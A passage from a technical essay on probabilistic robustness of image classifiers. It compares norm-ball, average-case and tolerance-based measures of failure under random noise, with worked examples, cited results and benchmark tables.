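where $L$ is the dimension of the noise and $\beta$ is the accepted chance of an unlucky sample. Choosing the weights of a linear classifier fits this form. With $L = 3{,}072$, $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ and $\beta$ at one in a million, the formula asks for about 47 million draws.

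These results do not carry over to neural networks in general. The smaller sets work when the constraint is concave in the noise, which makes the region of failures convex. A network's failures can instead surround the input, as they do for the classifier that errs everywhere beyond distance 5. Its failure region is a union of half-spaces, each convex and with negligible probability, that together contain practically all of the noise. Only the accounting rule still applies to such regions.

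Independence, the other condition, matters just as much. When Bertsimas and colleagues drop it, the exponent in their bound shrinks by a factor of $L$, and the sufficient radius for 0.1% rises from 0.37 to 20.6. Correlated noise can do more damage in practice too, so the larger radius isn't merely an artefact of the proof. If the noise brightens or darkens all pixels together by the same Gaussian amount, with a standard deviation of 0.1, each pixel is as noisy as before, but the push on a classifier with equal weights now has a standard deviation of 5.54, and the classifier fails on 46% of draws.

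### Boundedness in published definitions

Papers on probabilistic robustness usually put the bound into the definition, as Zhao does with a norm ball of radius $\gamma$. If this means truncating the noise, its original width can have almost no effect on the resulting distribution. For example, suppose the noise is Gaussian with $\sigma = 0.1$ and the limit is 8/255 per pixel, which is common for attacks on small images. Only about one draw in $10^{1{,}870}$ falls within the limit in all 3,072 pixels. In each pixel, the remaining density varies by only 5% between the centre and the edge, so the score measures robustness to nearly uniform noise.

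Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, explicitly require the support of the noise to lie within the perturbation budget, with "zero probability mass outside this budget". One of their examples is additive white Gaussian noise, which has unbounded support and so meets this condition only if it is altered.

Wang and colleagues' metric searches for the most harmful noise distribution within the budget. To enforce the limit, they squash each value by passing it through $\tanh$, which maps the whole line into the interval from −1 to 1, and multiplying by $\gamma$. Squashing, truncation and clipping respect the same limit but produce different noise, so the radius alone does not specify the noise. When the original noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation equal to the limit, truncation puts 7% of the draws within the outer tenth of the range, squashing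 puts 14% there, and clipping 37%.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* works on the cube $[0,1]^d$, and there the restriction has a mathematical purpose. The paper defines a density that gives more weight to images on which the classifier has a higher loss:

$$p_{\text{vic}}(x) = \frac{e^{c\,\ell(x)}}{\int e^{c\,\ell(u)}\,du}, \qquad c > 0.$$

This is a probability density only if the integral is finite. In the proof, the integral over the cube is finite because a continuous loss on a compact set is bounded. But over the whole space, cross-entropy is never negative, so $e^{c\,\ell(u)}$ is at least 1 everywhere, and the integral is at least the volume of the space, which is infinite. The density therefore does not exist for any classifier, even a very good one.

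Multiplying by a Gaussian density around the clean image, as the paper does to describe adversarial examples, makes the integral finite if the loss grows more slowly than the squared distance from that image. Cross-entropy grows at most linearly for a network built from linear layers and ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. The squared error of a linear predictor grows as fast as the squared distance, so the integral is finite only if the Gaussian factor falls off quickly enough. The paper's Gaussian is restricted to the cube, so strictly it is a truncated Gaussian, with the bias described above for dark pictures.

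Elsewhere the bound is just a convenience. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, study random changes to prompts and assume "to simplify the presentation" that each of the $n$ entries of the noise lies between $-c$ and $c$. An appendix drops this assumption. In the simple version, the outputs of a network component on $m$ inputs all stay within

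$$C + c\,\gamma\sqrt{2n\ln(2m/\varphi)}$$

of their clean values with probability at least $1-\varphi$. Here $C$ bounds the average shift that the noise causes, and $\gamma$ is the component's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input.

For independent Gaussian noise, a standard concentration theorem replaces $c\sqrt{n}$ with $\sigma$, which removes the dependence on dimension. In 3,072 dimensions, $c$ would have to be about $5.1\,\sigma$ to contain 99.9% of draws, making the second term roughly 280 times as large as the Gaussian version. Treating Gaussian noise as bounded can therefore give a much weaker certificate than using its actual tail.

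### Who justifies the radius

The threat model sets the radius for an attacker, but for unbounded noise the evaluator must calculate a radius $R$ from the noise distribution and an acceptable failure rate $\varepsilon$. Zhao points to two sources for such rates, the functional safety standard IEC 61508, which sets acceptable risk thresholds according to how critical a system is, and the ALARP principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". These requirements limit how often a system may fail, so they can justify a value of $\varepsilon$.

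In high dimensions, this calculation is sensitive to small errors in $\sigma$. If the true $\sigma$ is 0.125 and the engineer measured 0.1, the typical length of the noise is 6.93. Close to 100% of the noise then falls outside the ball of radius 5.76, although the report would list that share as 0.1%.

Wang and colleagues note that in earlier work, the assessor must justify the noise distribution with evidence from each application, which they consider often infeasible. Their method does not require the assessor to specify a distribution, but it still takes the perturbation budget as given, and the budget also needs evidence. Its size greatly affects the worst case. When they raised the limit per pixel from 4/255 to 16/255 for one network on CIFAR-10, the share of correctly classified images that withstood a standard attack fell from 34.9% to 0.05%, while the success rate under uniform random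 noise fell only from 99.7% to 97.3%.

An evaluator can avoid choosing a radius by reporting results at every radius. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that robustness is "a function, not a point". Their robustness curve $A(r)$ is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation of length up to $r$. Two models' curves can cross, so a ranking at one radius need not hold at another. Scionis and colleagues varied the radius in the Euclidean norm on CIFAR-10 and found that 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

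The ranking of two training methods can also reverse as random noise grows. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* reports success rates at several noise scales for a small network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. At scale 0.1, the method ALP beat the method TRADES by 90.5% to 89.1%. At scale 0.2, TRADES led by 56.2% to 49.4%.

To turn the curves into a ranking, Scionis and colleagues measure the gap between each model's curve and the best result of any model at each radius, and aggregate this gap over the whole range. This removes the reference radius, but a ranking still depends on how much weight each radius gets. For random noise and a linear classifier, the noise itself determines the weights. If all the clean inputs are correctly classified, the average failure probability is

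$$\int_0^\infty \big(1 - A(r)\big)\, g_\sigma(r)\, dr,$$

where $g_\sigma$ is the Gaussian density with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, everything the curve does beyond a radius of 0.5 adds at most $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$. No such formula exists for neural networks in general, because two networks can make their nearest error at the same distance and still fail on very different amounts of the space around the input.

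## Average error under noise and the distance to the nearest error

Average-case robustness is the expected loss under the perturbation distribution. For Gaussian noise, this expectation covers the whole support without needing a maximum radius. It weights each perturbation by its probability, so the remote regions that decide the worst case contribute almost nothing.

Definitions differ slightly in which label they compare the model's predictions with. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) measures the share of noisy copies that the model gives the same label as the clean input. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) uses the correct label instead, because otherwise a network that gives every copy the same wrong label would get a perfect score. For an input that the model classifies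 correctly, both definitions amount to measuring the failure probability $p$.

### When the average is finite

The average 0-1 loss exists under any noise because the loss always lies between 0 and 1. An unbounded loss has a finite average only if the noise has light enough tails. Suppose the loss grows like $t^k$ when the noise pushes the input a distance $t$ past the boundary, and the probability of exceeding that distance falls like $t^{-\alpha}$. The average is then finite only if $k < \alpha$. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has $\alpha = 3$, so the squared error has a finite average under it and the cubed error doesn't. Gaussian tails fall faster than any power, so the average is finite for every loss that grows like a power. However, a loss that grows like $e^{ct^2}$ has an infinite average under Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ if $c \ge 1/(2\sigma^2)$.

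This matters for Cauchy noise, a bell-shaped distribution with $\alpha = 1$. Wang, Webb and Rainforth suggest it to anyone worried about large perturbations, and they trained a network on handwritten digits with Cauchy noise and cross-entropy. For a linear classifier, cross-entropy grows linearly on the wrong side of the boundary, so its average under Cauchy noise is infinite. Their theorem about generalisation assumes a bounded loss, so it doesn't cover this combination. Training still worked (any finite batch has a finite average), and the network performed decently under uniform noise, as measured by the 0-1 loss.

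A finite average can still be a poor measure of failures. If we treat the score of the linear classifier in the running example as the log-odds of the correct label, the average cross-entropy at $\sigma = 0.1$ is 0.475. Multiplying the weights and bias by ten lowers it to 0.011, but every input keeps its predicted label and the error probability $p$ stays at $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$.

### Training on noisy images

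The usual way to lower the average is noise augmentation, adding fresh random noise to an image each time the network trains on it. Wang, Webb and Rainforth derive the method from what they call the statistically robust risk, the loss averaged over both the data and the noise. They found that one noisy copy per image is enough to estimate this risk, because the errors of the individual estimates largely cancel over a big data set and a minority of fragile images accounts for most of the total. Training with five copies gave similar results. Noise augmentation therefore takes no more computation than ordinary training.

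They compared it on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, where the network trains on perturbations that an attack has found. The attack was PGD (projected gradient descent), which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the norm ball. The noise was uniform with a limit per pixel, and a limit of 0.157 on their scale is roughly 8/255. The figures are test accuracies:

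| Test condition | Ordinary training | Noise up to 0.157 | Noise up to 0.5 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 92.9% | 92.2% | 87.9% | 88.1% |
| Noise up to 0.157 | 89.4% | 92.4% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Noise up to 0.5 | 57.6% | 76.0% | 89.9% | 86.1% |
| Attack up to 0.157 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 40.1% |

Against noise, training with matching noise augmentation beat adversarial training by about four points and took a sixth of the time. It also generalised better. The adversarially trained network resisted the attack on 67.3% of its training images but only 40.1% of test images, a much wider gap than any in the noise tests.

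Noise augmentation doesn't bring the failure rate close to zero, though. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with noise of $\sigma = 0.15$, and it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. According to *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026), accuracy on clean images declines as the training noise grows, and extreme noise leaves a network doing little more than comparing each input with the average image of each class.

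### What an average can hide

For a single input, the average 0-1 loss under noise is the probability of failure, so it counts every failure in full. This removes most of the standard objection to averages, that they hide rare failures. In the running example, someone who considers one error every 32 hours too many can reject the classifier based on its average loss.

Averaging over inputs hides how failures are distributed among them. An overall failure rate of 0.1% could mean that every image fails on one draw in a thousand, or that one image in a thousand always fails. Wang, Webb and Rainforth plotted the failure rate for each CIFAR-10 test image and found that more than 80% of images had practically no failures under either adversarial training or noise augmentation. Nearly all the remaining images failed on almost every draw under adversarial training, whereas many failed only some of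 the time under noise augmentation. Han and colleagues found large differences between classes, with one network much more robust on frogs than on aeroplanes.

Averaging over kinds of noise is riskier still. Corruption benchmarks do this. The headline score of the one that Ford and colleagues used is the mean accuracy over 15 corruptions, such as blur, fog and noise, at five levels of severity. On the CIFAR-10 version, noise augmentation with $\sigma$ up to 0.1 raised the mean from 76.3% to 81.2%. The same augmentation lowered accuracy on images with altered contrast from 92.2% to 58.9%, and from 85.7% to 19.4% at the most severe level. A user whose camera often loses contrast would be much worse off with the augmented model, despite its higher average.

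### From a failure rate to a distance

Average error also carries information about the worst case nearby. For a linear classifier, the information is complete. The region of errors is a half-space at distance $m$, and the failure probability is $p = \Phi(-m/\sigma)$. Since $\Phi$ is strictly increasing, it has an inverse $\Phi^{-1}$, which turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. Applying it to both sides gives $\Phi^{-1}(p) = -m/\sigma$, and so

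$$m = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

In the running example, $\Phi^{-1}(2.9 \times 10^{-7}) = -5$, so the distance is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, as expected. Randomised smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input, uses the same formula for its certificates.

An evaluator can estimate this distance without observing a one-in-3.5-million event. At $\sigma = 0.25$ the classifier fails on 2.3% of draws, and 1,000 draws would typically give an estimate between 0.48 and 0.52.

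The relation also shows that even a large drop in the failure rate moves the nearest error only a little farther away. At $\sigma = 0.1$, cutting the rate from 1% to one in a million increases the distance from 0.23 to 0.48. Ford and colleagues point out that, for CIFAR-10 images, an error at distance 0.23 is more than 20 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is.

### Does the relation hold for neural networks?

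A network's boundary is curved, but a smooth surface is nearly flat at small enough scales. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) proves that, for small Gaussian noise near a smooth boundary, the leading term of the crossing probability is $\Phi(-\text{distance}/\text{noise scale})$, the same as for a half-space.

"Small" is a demanding condition in high dimensions. Suppose the boundary in the running example is part of a sphere of radius 100 around the region of correct answers, with its nearest point still 0.5 from the input. Over the length of a typical perturbation, this boundary departs from a plane by only 0.15. But practically every draw has about that length and runs almost parallel to that plane, so it ends about 0.15 closer to the boundary than it would if the boundary were flat. A draw now has to move only 0.35 in the direction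 of the nearest error to cross the boundary, and the failure probability rises to about $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$, more than 900 times the value for a flat boundary. If the sphere encloses the errors instead, with the nearest error still 0.5 away, the required distance is 0.65 and the probability drops to about $3 \times 10^{-11}$.

Ford and colleagues tested whether the half-space relation holds for real networks, using three networks for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, some trained with noise augmentation or adversarial training. For each test image, they estimated the noise level $\sigma$ at which the network errs on 1% of draws. The relation predicts that the nearest error is then at distance $2.33\,\sigma$. They searched for the nearest error with PGD and plotted the distance found against $\sigma$, using medians over groups of 50 images. Most points fell close to the predicted line. The adversarially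 trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

This is good evidence for the typical image, but PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than the plotted ones. Individual images can also fall far from the line. For the ImageNet picture that a network mistook for a miniature poodle on 0.1% of noise draws, the relation predicts an error at distance 0.246. An attack aimed at a specific label found one at 0.189, reasonably close to the prediction, but an attack that accepted any wrong label found one at 0.024. A flat boundary that close would make the network fail on 38% of draws.

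Han and colleagues instead calculate the failure rate from the boundary. With several classes there are several boundaries, so their formula uses a multivariate Gaussian probability to account for the angles between them. Simply adding up the chances of crossing each boundary would count some failures twice. The formula is exact for linear models. For a network they use a linear approximation, and the better of their two versions needs about 5 noisy copies per image, compared with about 10,000 for plain sampling. The estimate was most accurate for weak noise and for networks trained to be smoother. However, they checked it against samples of 10,000 draws, which are too few to measure a failure rate of one in a million accurately.

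### Training against one and testing on the other

If noise errors and nearby errors roughly reflect the same boundary, improving robustness to either should help with the other. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training and noise augmentation both raised the tolerable noise level and the distance to the nearest error, though adversarial training raised the distance more and noise augmentation raised the noise level more. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) describes one mechanism behind the transfer. Attacks on ordinary networks tend to exploit high frequencies, meaning rapid changes from pixel to pixel, and adversarial training makes a network rely on them less.

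The near-zero scores of noise-trained networks in the table above seem to contradict this, but the size of the attack probably explains them. A limit of 8/255 per pixel lets an attacker move a CIFAR-10 image by as much as 1.74. To withstand a change that large, a linear classifier with equal weights would have to fail on fewer than 1% of noise draws even at $\sigma = 0.75$. Noise augmentation can double or triple the distance to the nearest error and still leave that error well within the attacker's reach.

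Robustness to small worst-case perturbations can also improve while robustness to random noise gets worse. An adversarially trained network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, classified 78.2% of images correctly under Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Earlier work had found that the adversarially trained network's robustness comes from thresholding the pixels, which turns greys into black or white. Small perturbations then have no effect, but larger noise pushes pixels across the threshold.

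Ford and colleagues still recommend noise as a check on claimed defences. They tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that had looked robust only because they stopped attacks from finding errors. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. The check takes little compute and doesn't depend on how well the attack is written.

### A bound for every classifier

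A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, requires no assumption about the shape of the boundary. Let $E$ be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and let $p$, below one half, be the probability that a noisy copy of $x$ lands in $E$. Now enlarge $E$ by adding every point within a distance $r$ of it. The theorem states that the noise lands in the enlarged set with probability at least

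$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

Among all sets with the same probability, half-spaces grow the least when enlarged, and the bound is exact for them. Setting $r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ makes the bound equal to $\Phi(0) = 1/2$, so at least half of the noisy copies lie within distance $r$ of an error. This distance is 0.5 for any classifier with the failure probability of the running example.

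The theorem applies to the noisy copies, not the clean image. For an arbitrary classifier, the bound on the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is much weaker. If the classifier fails on slightly more than 1% of draws at $\sigma = 0.1$, it must make an error within 5.71 of the clean image, the radius of the ball that holds 99% of the noise. A linear classifier with the same failure rate makes an error within 0.23.

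Ford and colleagues compared their five networks with the bound by drawing 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and running PGD from every copy. The median distances to an error were close to the maximum the theorem allows, so these networks could not have been much more robust on noisy images without making fewer errors in noise. At $\sigma = 0.6$, the failure rate would have to be below $10^{-15}$ before the typical noisy image could be more than 5 away from an error.

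### Why random directions need more length

A perturbation of length $L$ in a random direction moves the input toward a flat boundary by an amount that is close to Gaussian with standard deviation $L/\sqrt{d}$. To cross a boundary at distance $m$ with probability $p$, it therefore needs a length of about

$$L = \frac{m\sqrt{d}}{-\Phi^{-1}(p)}.$$

The shortest perturbation that fools the classifier has length only $m$. For the running example and a failure rate of 1%, $L$ is 11.9, or 24 times $m$. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues places this ratio between 17 and 59. Their measurements suggest that the gap also occurs with curved boundaries. On the task of telling 4s from 5s, the linear classifier withstood random perturbations 12 times as long as the shortest fooling one, compared with 11 times for the quadratic classifier and 10 times for the cubic.

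*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) analyses an attacker with partial control over the perturbation's direction, who gets a random subspace of dimension $k$ and can pick the best perturbation inside it. A random subspace captures about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of the length of any fixed direction, so the required length falls from about $m\sqrt{d}$ for a random direction to about $m\sqrt{d/k}$. With control over 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a length of about $10m$. In the running example, this attacker would control 31 of the 3,072 dimensions and need a perturbation of length about 5, slightly shorter than ordinary noise at $\sigma = 0.1$.

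### Attacks as a proxy for noise

Safety evaluations often use attacks even where nobody expects an attacker, on the theory that a model that withstands the worst perturbations will also withstand noise. A successful attack is much weaker evidence that noise will cause errors. In *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?* (Sutton, 2024), attacks on networks trained to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes succeeded on about 90% of the test images that the networks had classified correctly. For each of these images, Sutton and his collaborators drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball twice as large as the smallest successful attack. Only 0.17% of the images were misclassified even once. With a ball five times as large, the share was 2.6%. Flat boundaries would produce a smaller share, so either the boundaries curve around the images or the attacks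 missed closer errors.

In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) drew up to 700,000 random perturbations of a fixed size per image and counted the image as misclassified if any of them fooled ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Adversarial attacks of the same size still fooled it on far more images, and the random search matched them only when the perturbations were large.

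To measure how special an attack's direction is, he mixes it with noise. Let $v$ be the direction of the attack, scaled to length 1. He draws a Gaussian vector with standard deviation 1 per entry, adds $\kappa v$, and rescales the result to the size of the attack. When the concentration factor $\kappa$ is 0, the direction is purely random, and as $\kappa$ grows, the draws approach the attack. The directional risk is the share of draws that fool the network. As a reference he uses $\kappa^* = D^{1/4}$, where $D$ is the number of input values. For ImageNet pictures, $\kappa^*$ is about 19, and the draws are still within about three degrees of a right angle to the attack.

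The results below are for ResNet-50 on 2,000 ImageNet pictures, with each pixel changed by at most 4/255. FGSM is a single-step attack. Rossolini's noise-aware attack averages the loss gradient over noisy points around its current direction.

| Attack | Success rate | Directional risk at $\kappa^*$ | $\kappa$ needed for a risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 0.015 | 244 |
| FGSM | 92.9% | 0.094 | 52 |
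| Noise-aware attack | 99.0% | 0.106 | 41 |

PGD has the highest success rate and the lowest directional risk. It finds errors in very narrow cones, while the cruder FGSM tends to find them in broader regions. Ranking attacks by success rate alone would therefore favor PGD, the attack that is least informative about noise. The same pattern appears in three other networks and on CIFAR-10.

Even the directional risk of 0.106 is not a 10.6% risk under noise. The shift of $\kappa^*$ is small compared with the length of the whole random vector, which is Rossolini's reason for choosing it, but the label depends on the movement along particular directions. Pure noise moves 19 standard deviations along a direction fixed beforehand with a probability below $10^{-80}$. For a linear classifier, the directional risk is approximately

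$$\Phi\!\left(\kappa - \frac{m\sqrt{D}}{r}\right),$$

where $r$ is the length of the perturbation. In the running example with $r = 5.54$, this is $\Phi(\kappa - 5)$. The risk is one in 3.5 million at $\kappa = 0$ and about 99% at the reference value, which is 7.4 in 3,072 dimensions. Rossolini presents $\kappa^*$ as a convenient reference point and not as a universal choice, and he found that the ranking of images by directional risk drifts away from their ranking under pure noise as $\kappa$ rises. The gap between a 99% success rate and a risk of 0.106 therefore probably understates how far attacks are from noise.

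Part of the gap between noise and attacks comes from how size is measured. Under a per-pixel limit, rescaled Gaussian noise reaches the limit only in its largest entry, and a typical entry is about a fifth as large, whereas an attack can use the full limit in nearly every pixel. Giving the noise and the attack the same Euclidean length removes this advantage, but a large gap remains. At length 1, PGD succeeded on 99.9% of images, while the directional risk was 0.053.

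A successful attack proves that an error exists within a given distance, but it doesn't show how likely failure is. Rossolini concludes only that evaluators should report the risk under random perturbations alongside attack results.

His perturbations all have the same size, which is a minor restriction for Gaussian noise of known $\sigma$, since its length hardly varies in high dimensions. But the sizes he tested are small. A length of 1 spread over about 150,000 colour values corresponds to $\sigma \approx 0.0026$, less than one step on the 0–255 scale. When the noise strength varies between scenes, as it does in a camera at dusk, the failure probability must also be averaged over those strengths, and the strongest noise may account for nearly all of that average.

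## Accepting a stated failure rate

Setting a limit on the failure probability turns it into a requirement. Let $p(x)$ be the failure probability at an input $x$. A model is probabilistically robust at $x$ with tolerance $\rho$ if $p(x) \le \rho$. The linear classifier in the running example has $p = 2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, so it passes with a tolerance of one in a million and fails with a tolerance of one in ten million. It failed the norm-ball test at both rates.

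Robey and colleagues, who borrowed the idea from the chance constraints of operations research and control theory, extended it from the 0-1 loss to other losses by means of a quantile:

$$\rho\text{-}\operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{\delta \sim P}\, \ell\big(h(x+\delta), y\big) = \inf\Big\{\, t : \Pr_{\delta \sim P}\big[\ell\big(h(x+\delta), y\big) > t\big] \le \rho \Big\}.$$

The $\rho$-essential supremum is the smallest level that the loss exceeds on at most a share $\rho$ of draws. With $\rho = 0.01$, it is the 99th percentile of the loss. Bungert and colleagues point out that people in finance have long used the same quantity, which they call "value at risk". With the 0-1 loss, it is 0 if $p(x) \le \rho$ and 1 otherwise, which is the same as the pass-or-fail test.

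### A finite number under any noise

Suppose the loss is finite on every draw. As $t$ grows, the probability that the loss exceeds $t$ shrinks to zero, so for any $\rho > 0$ it falls to $\rho$ or below at some finite $t$. The quantile is therefore finite. This holds even if the noise is unbounded, the tail is heavy and there is no finite average.

If the linear predictor fits the clean input exactly, its absolute error under Gaussian noise exceeds $3.29\,\sigma\|w\|$ on one draw in a thousand. With $\sigma = 0.1$, this threshold is 0.00033 for the nearly flat predictor with $\|w\| = 0.001$ and 329 for the steep one with $\|w\| = 1{,}000$, although the worst-case error is infinite for both. Under Cauchy noise with a scale of 0.1 and $\|w\| = 1$, the average absolute error is infinite, but its 99.9% quantile is 64.

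At $\rho = 0$ the definition reduces to the essential supremum, which is the vacuous case. Under Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$, a linear classifier needs a margin of 0.48 for a failure rate of one in a million, 0.60 for one in a billion, and 0.70 for one in a trillion, and no finite margin achieves a failure rate of zero.

Robey and colleagues write that $\rho = 1/2$ recovers the average loss if the noise is symmetric, as Gaussian noise is. This is wrong for most losses. Let $\delta$ be a single Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the loss be $\delta^2$. The average loss is 1. Half of all draws lie within 0.674 of zero, so the median loss is $0.674^2 \approx 0.455$. The two differ because squaring makes both tails positive, so the loss is not symmetric. The claim also fails for the 0-1 loss. At an input with $p = 0.4$, the average is 0.4 and the median is 0.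 The claim does hold for a loss that is linear in the noise. The error matters little for their method, which is meant for tolerances near zero.

### One input or a whole data set

The tolerance limits failures at a single input, so an evaluator also has to report what share of inputs meet it. Robey and colleagues call this share the quantile accuracy. The share only loosely determines the overall failure rate. If 90% of inputs pass at a tolerance of 1%, the overall rate can be anything from 0.1% to 10.9%, depending mainly on how often the system fails at the other inputs. Zhao distinguishes local robustness, at one input, from total robustness, averaged over the inputs that the system will encounter.

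Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, defined a failure rate over the whole input distribution. They considered the usual requirement at a single input too strong, because it counts perturbations that practically never occur, and too weak, because it guarantees nothing about other inputs. Their definition considers pairs of inputs drawn from the data distribution that lie within a set distance of each other. With probability at least $1-\rho$, the network's outputs for such a pair must differ by at most $k$ times the distance between the inputs.

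Measuring the failure rate over pairs of nearby inputs drawn from the data is attractive because the data determine which perturbations matter and nobody has to invent a noise model. However, two photographs drawn independently are almost never close together, so nearby pairs of images are very hard to sample. Mangal and colleagues suggest using a standard distribution when the real one is unknown, but this again requires choosing a noise model. A limit on the failure rate over pairs also allows a few inputs to fail every time.

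Levene and Harris compute a quantile of the error under unbounded Gaussian noise. They add noise to the numeric features of every input in a data set, scaled to each feature's standard deviation, and calculate the mean squared error over the whole set. They repeat this with fresh noise and find the level that the error stays below 95% of the time. They then divide that level by the error without noise and plot the ratio against the noise scale $\sigma$ to get a robustness curve. When all features are perturbed, the curve reaches 2 at $\sigma = 0.055$ for a network that predicts cancer deaths from the calendar year, at 0.15 for handwritten digits and at 0.30 for breast cancer diagnoses. For heart disease it is only 1.94 at $\sigma = 1$.

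The reported quantile describes the average error over a data set, so it doesn't limit how often any particular input fails. Good and bad draws largely cancel in that average. If each input's error were an independent squared Gaussian, the 95% quantile would be 3.8 times the mean for one input, 1.45 times for the average of 31 inputs and 1.07 times for the average of 1,000. The two smallest data sets have 31 inputs and the digit test uses 1,000, so for digits the reported figure is probably close to an ordinary average.

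Their index for comparing data sets has a separate problem, because it rescales all curves to the same height. It ranks the cancer-deaths network as the most robust of the five, even though it takes the least noise to double that network's error. The heart disease network comes fourth.

### What a tolerance gains in theory

Robey and colleagues calculated the gain from a tolerance in a simple case. The data form two Gaussian clusters with standard deviation 1 in every direction, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the perturbation is uniform over a Euclidean ball of radius $R < \|\mu\|$. With tolerance $\rho$, a linear classifier passes at a correctly classified input if the boundary is at least a distance $v_\rho$ away. A share $\rho$ of the ball lies farther than $v_\rho$ from its centre along any given direction. At zero tolerance, $v_\rho$ is the full radius $R$. For a fixed positive tolerance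 in high dimension $d$, it is only about $-R\,\Phi^{-1}(\rho)/\sqrt{d}$, because a random perturbation usually moves the input very little along any fixed direction.

With $\|\mu\| = 2$, $R = 1$, $d = 3{,}072$ and two equally common classes, the best classifier mislabels 2.3% of clean inputs. The share of inputs that fail the robustness test is 2.5% with a tolerance of 1%, 2.8% with a tolerance of one in a million, and 15.9% with no tolerance. The gap between this share and the clean error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ for any fixed tolerance $\rho$ between 0 and one half, but does not vanish at $\rho = 0$. Robey and colleagues describe this jump as a phase transition.

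The jump appears only in the limit of growing dimension. In 3,072 dimensions, $v_\rho$ rises continuously to $R$ as the tolerance falls, although it reaches $R/2$ only at a tolerance of about $10^{-194}$. More importantly, the result keeps $R$ fixed as the dimension grows, so the noise becomes weaker in each direction. Gaussian noise with a fixed $\sigma$ per entry does not weaken this way, and $v_\rho = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\rho)$ in any dimension. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the share of failing inputs is 3.9% at a tolerance of 1% and 6.4% at one in a million, however large $d$ is. A tolerance still helps greatly under Gaussian noise, because at zero tolerance every linear classifier that uses both labels fails on all inputs.

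A tolerance can also reduce the number of training examples a learner needs. For any $\rho_0$ between 0 and one half, Robey and colleagues construct a set of classifiers for which the number needed grows like $\log_2(1/\rho_0)$ at zero tolerance but stays constant for tolerances from $\rho_0$ to $1-\rho_0$. When $\rho_0$ is one in a million, the logarithm is about 20, so the saving in this example is modest.

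Other sets of classifiers can't be learned by a proper learner even when some failures are tolerated. A proper learner has to return a classifier from the set it was given, as ordinary network training does. The richness of such a set is measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. In *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) construct, for every tolerance $\rho$ from 0 up to but not including 1, a set with VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn. A finite VC dimension is therefore not enough here, though it is enough for ordinary learning.

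Their construction exploits the hard threshold. They choose many points, surround each with its own ball of uniform noise, and let all the classifiers err on exactly a share $\rho$ of every ball, which the criterion permits. Each classifier then errs slightly more in its own selection of balls, just enough to exceed the limit there. These extra error regions are so small and scattered that the VC dimension stays at 1, yet every possible pattern of passes and failures across the points comes from some classifier. A learner that sees which training points pass therefore learns nothing about the other points. For any proper learner and any sample size, there is such a set of classifiers and a data distribution on which, with probability at least 1/7, the learner picks a classifier that fails on more than 1/8 of the data, even though another classifier in the set never fails.

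Such classifiers are contrived, and the theorem doesn't imply that real networks will behave this way, but it does rule out a general guarantee for the hard threshold. Raman and colleagues also show that if the loss changes gradually with the failure probability $p$ instead of jumping at $\rho$, minimising the average loss on the training data works for every set of classifiers with finite VC dimension. One such loss is $\min(p/\rho,\,1)$, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 at the tolerance $\rho$.

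### Training for a tolerance

The hard threshold is also hard to train on, because a small change in the network's weights usually leaves the pass-or-fail result unchanged, so the result doesn't show how to adjust them. Robey and colleagues instead minimise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss over the worst share $\rho$ of perturbations, which is never smaller than the quantile. With the 0-1 loss, CVaR equals $\min(p/\rho,\,1)$, which rises steadily with the failure rate $p$ until $p$ reaches $\rho$.

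Their algorithm trains on random perturbations and never uses an attack. For each training image, it draws a batch of perturbations and calculates the loss on each. It adjusts a cutoff until about a fraction $\rho$ of the losses lie above it, then changes the network's weights to reduce the amounts by which the losses exceed the cutoff.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise of up to 8/255 per pixel:

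| Training | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under noise | Images robust to 99% of noise | Accuracy under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Noise augmentation | 94.21% | 91.15% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| PGD adversarial training | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| CVaR training | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

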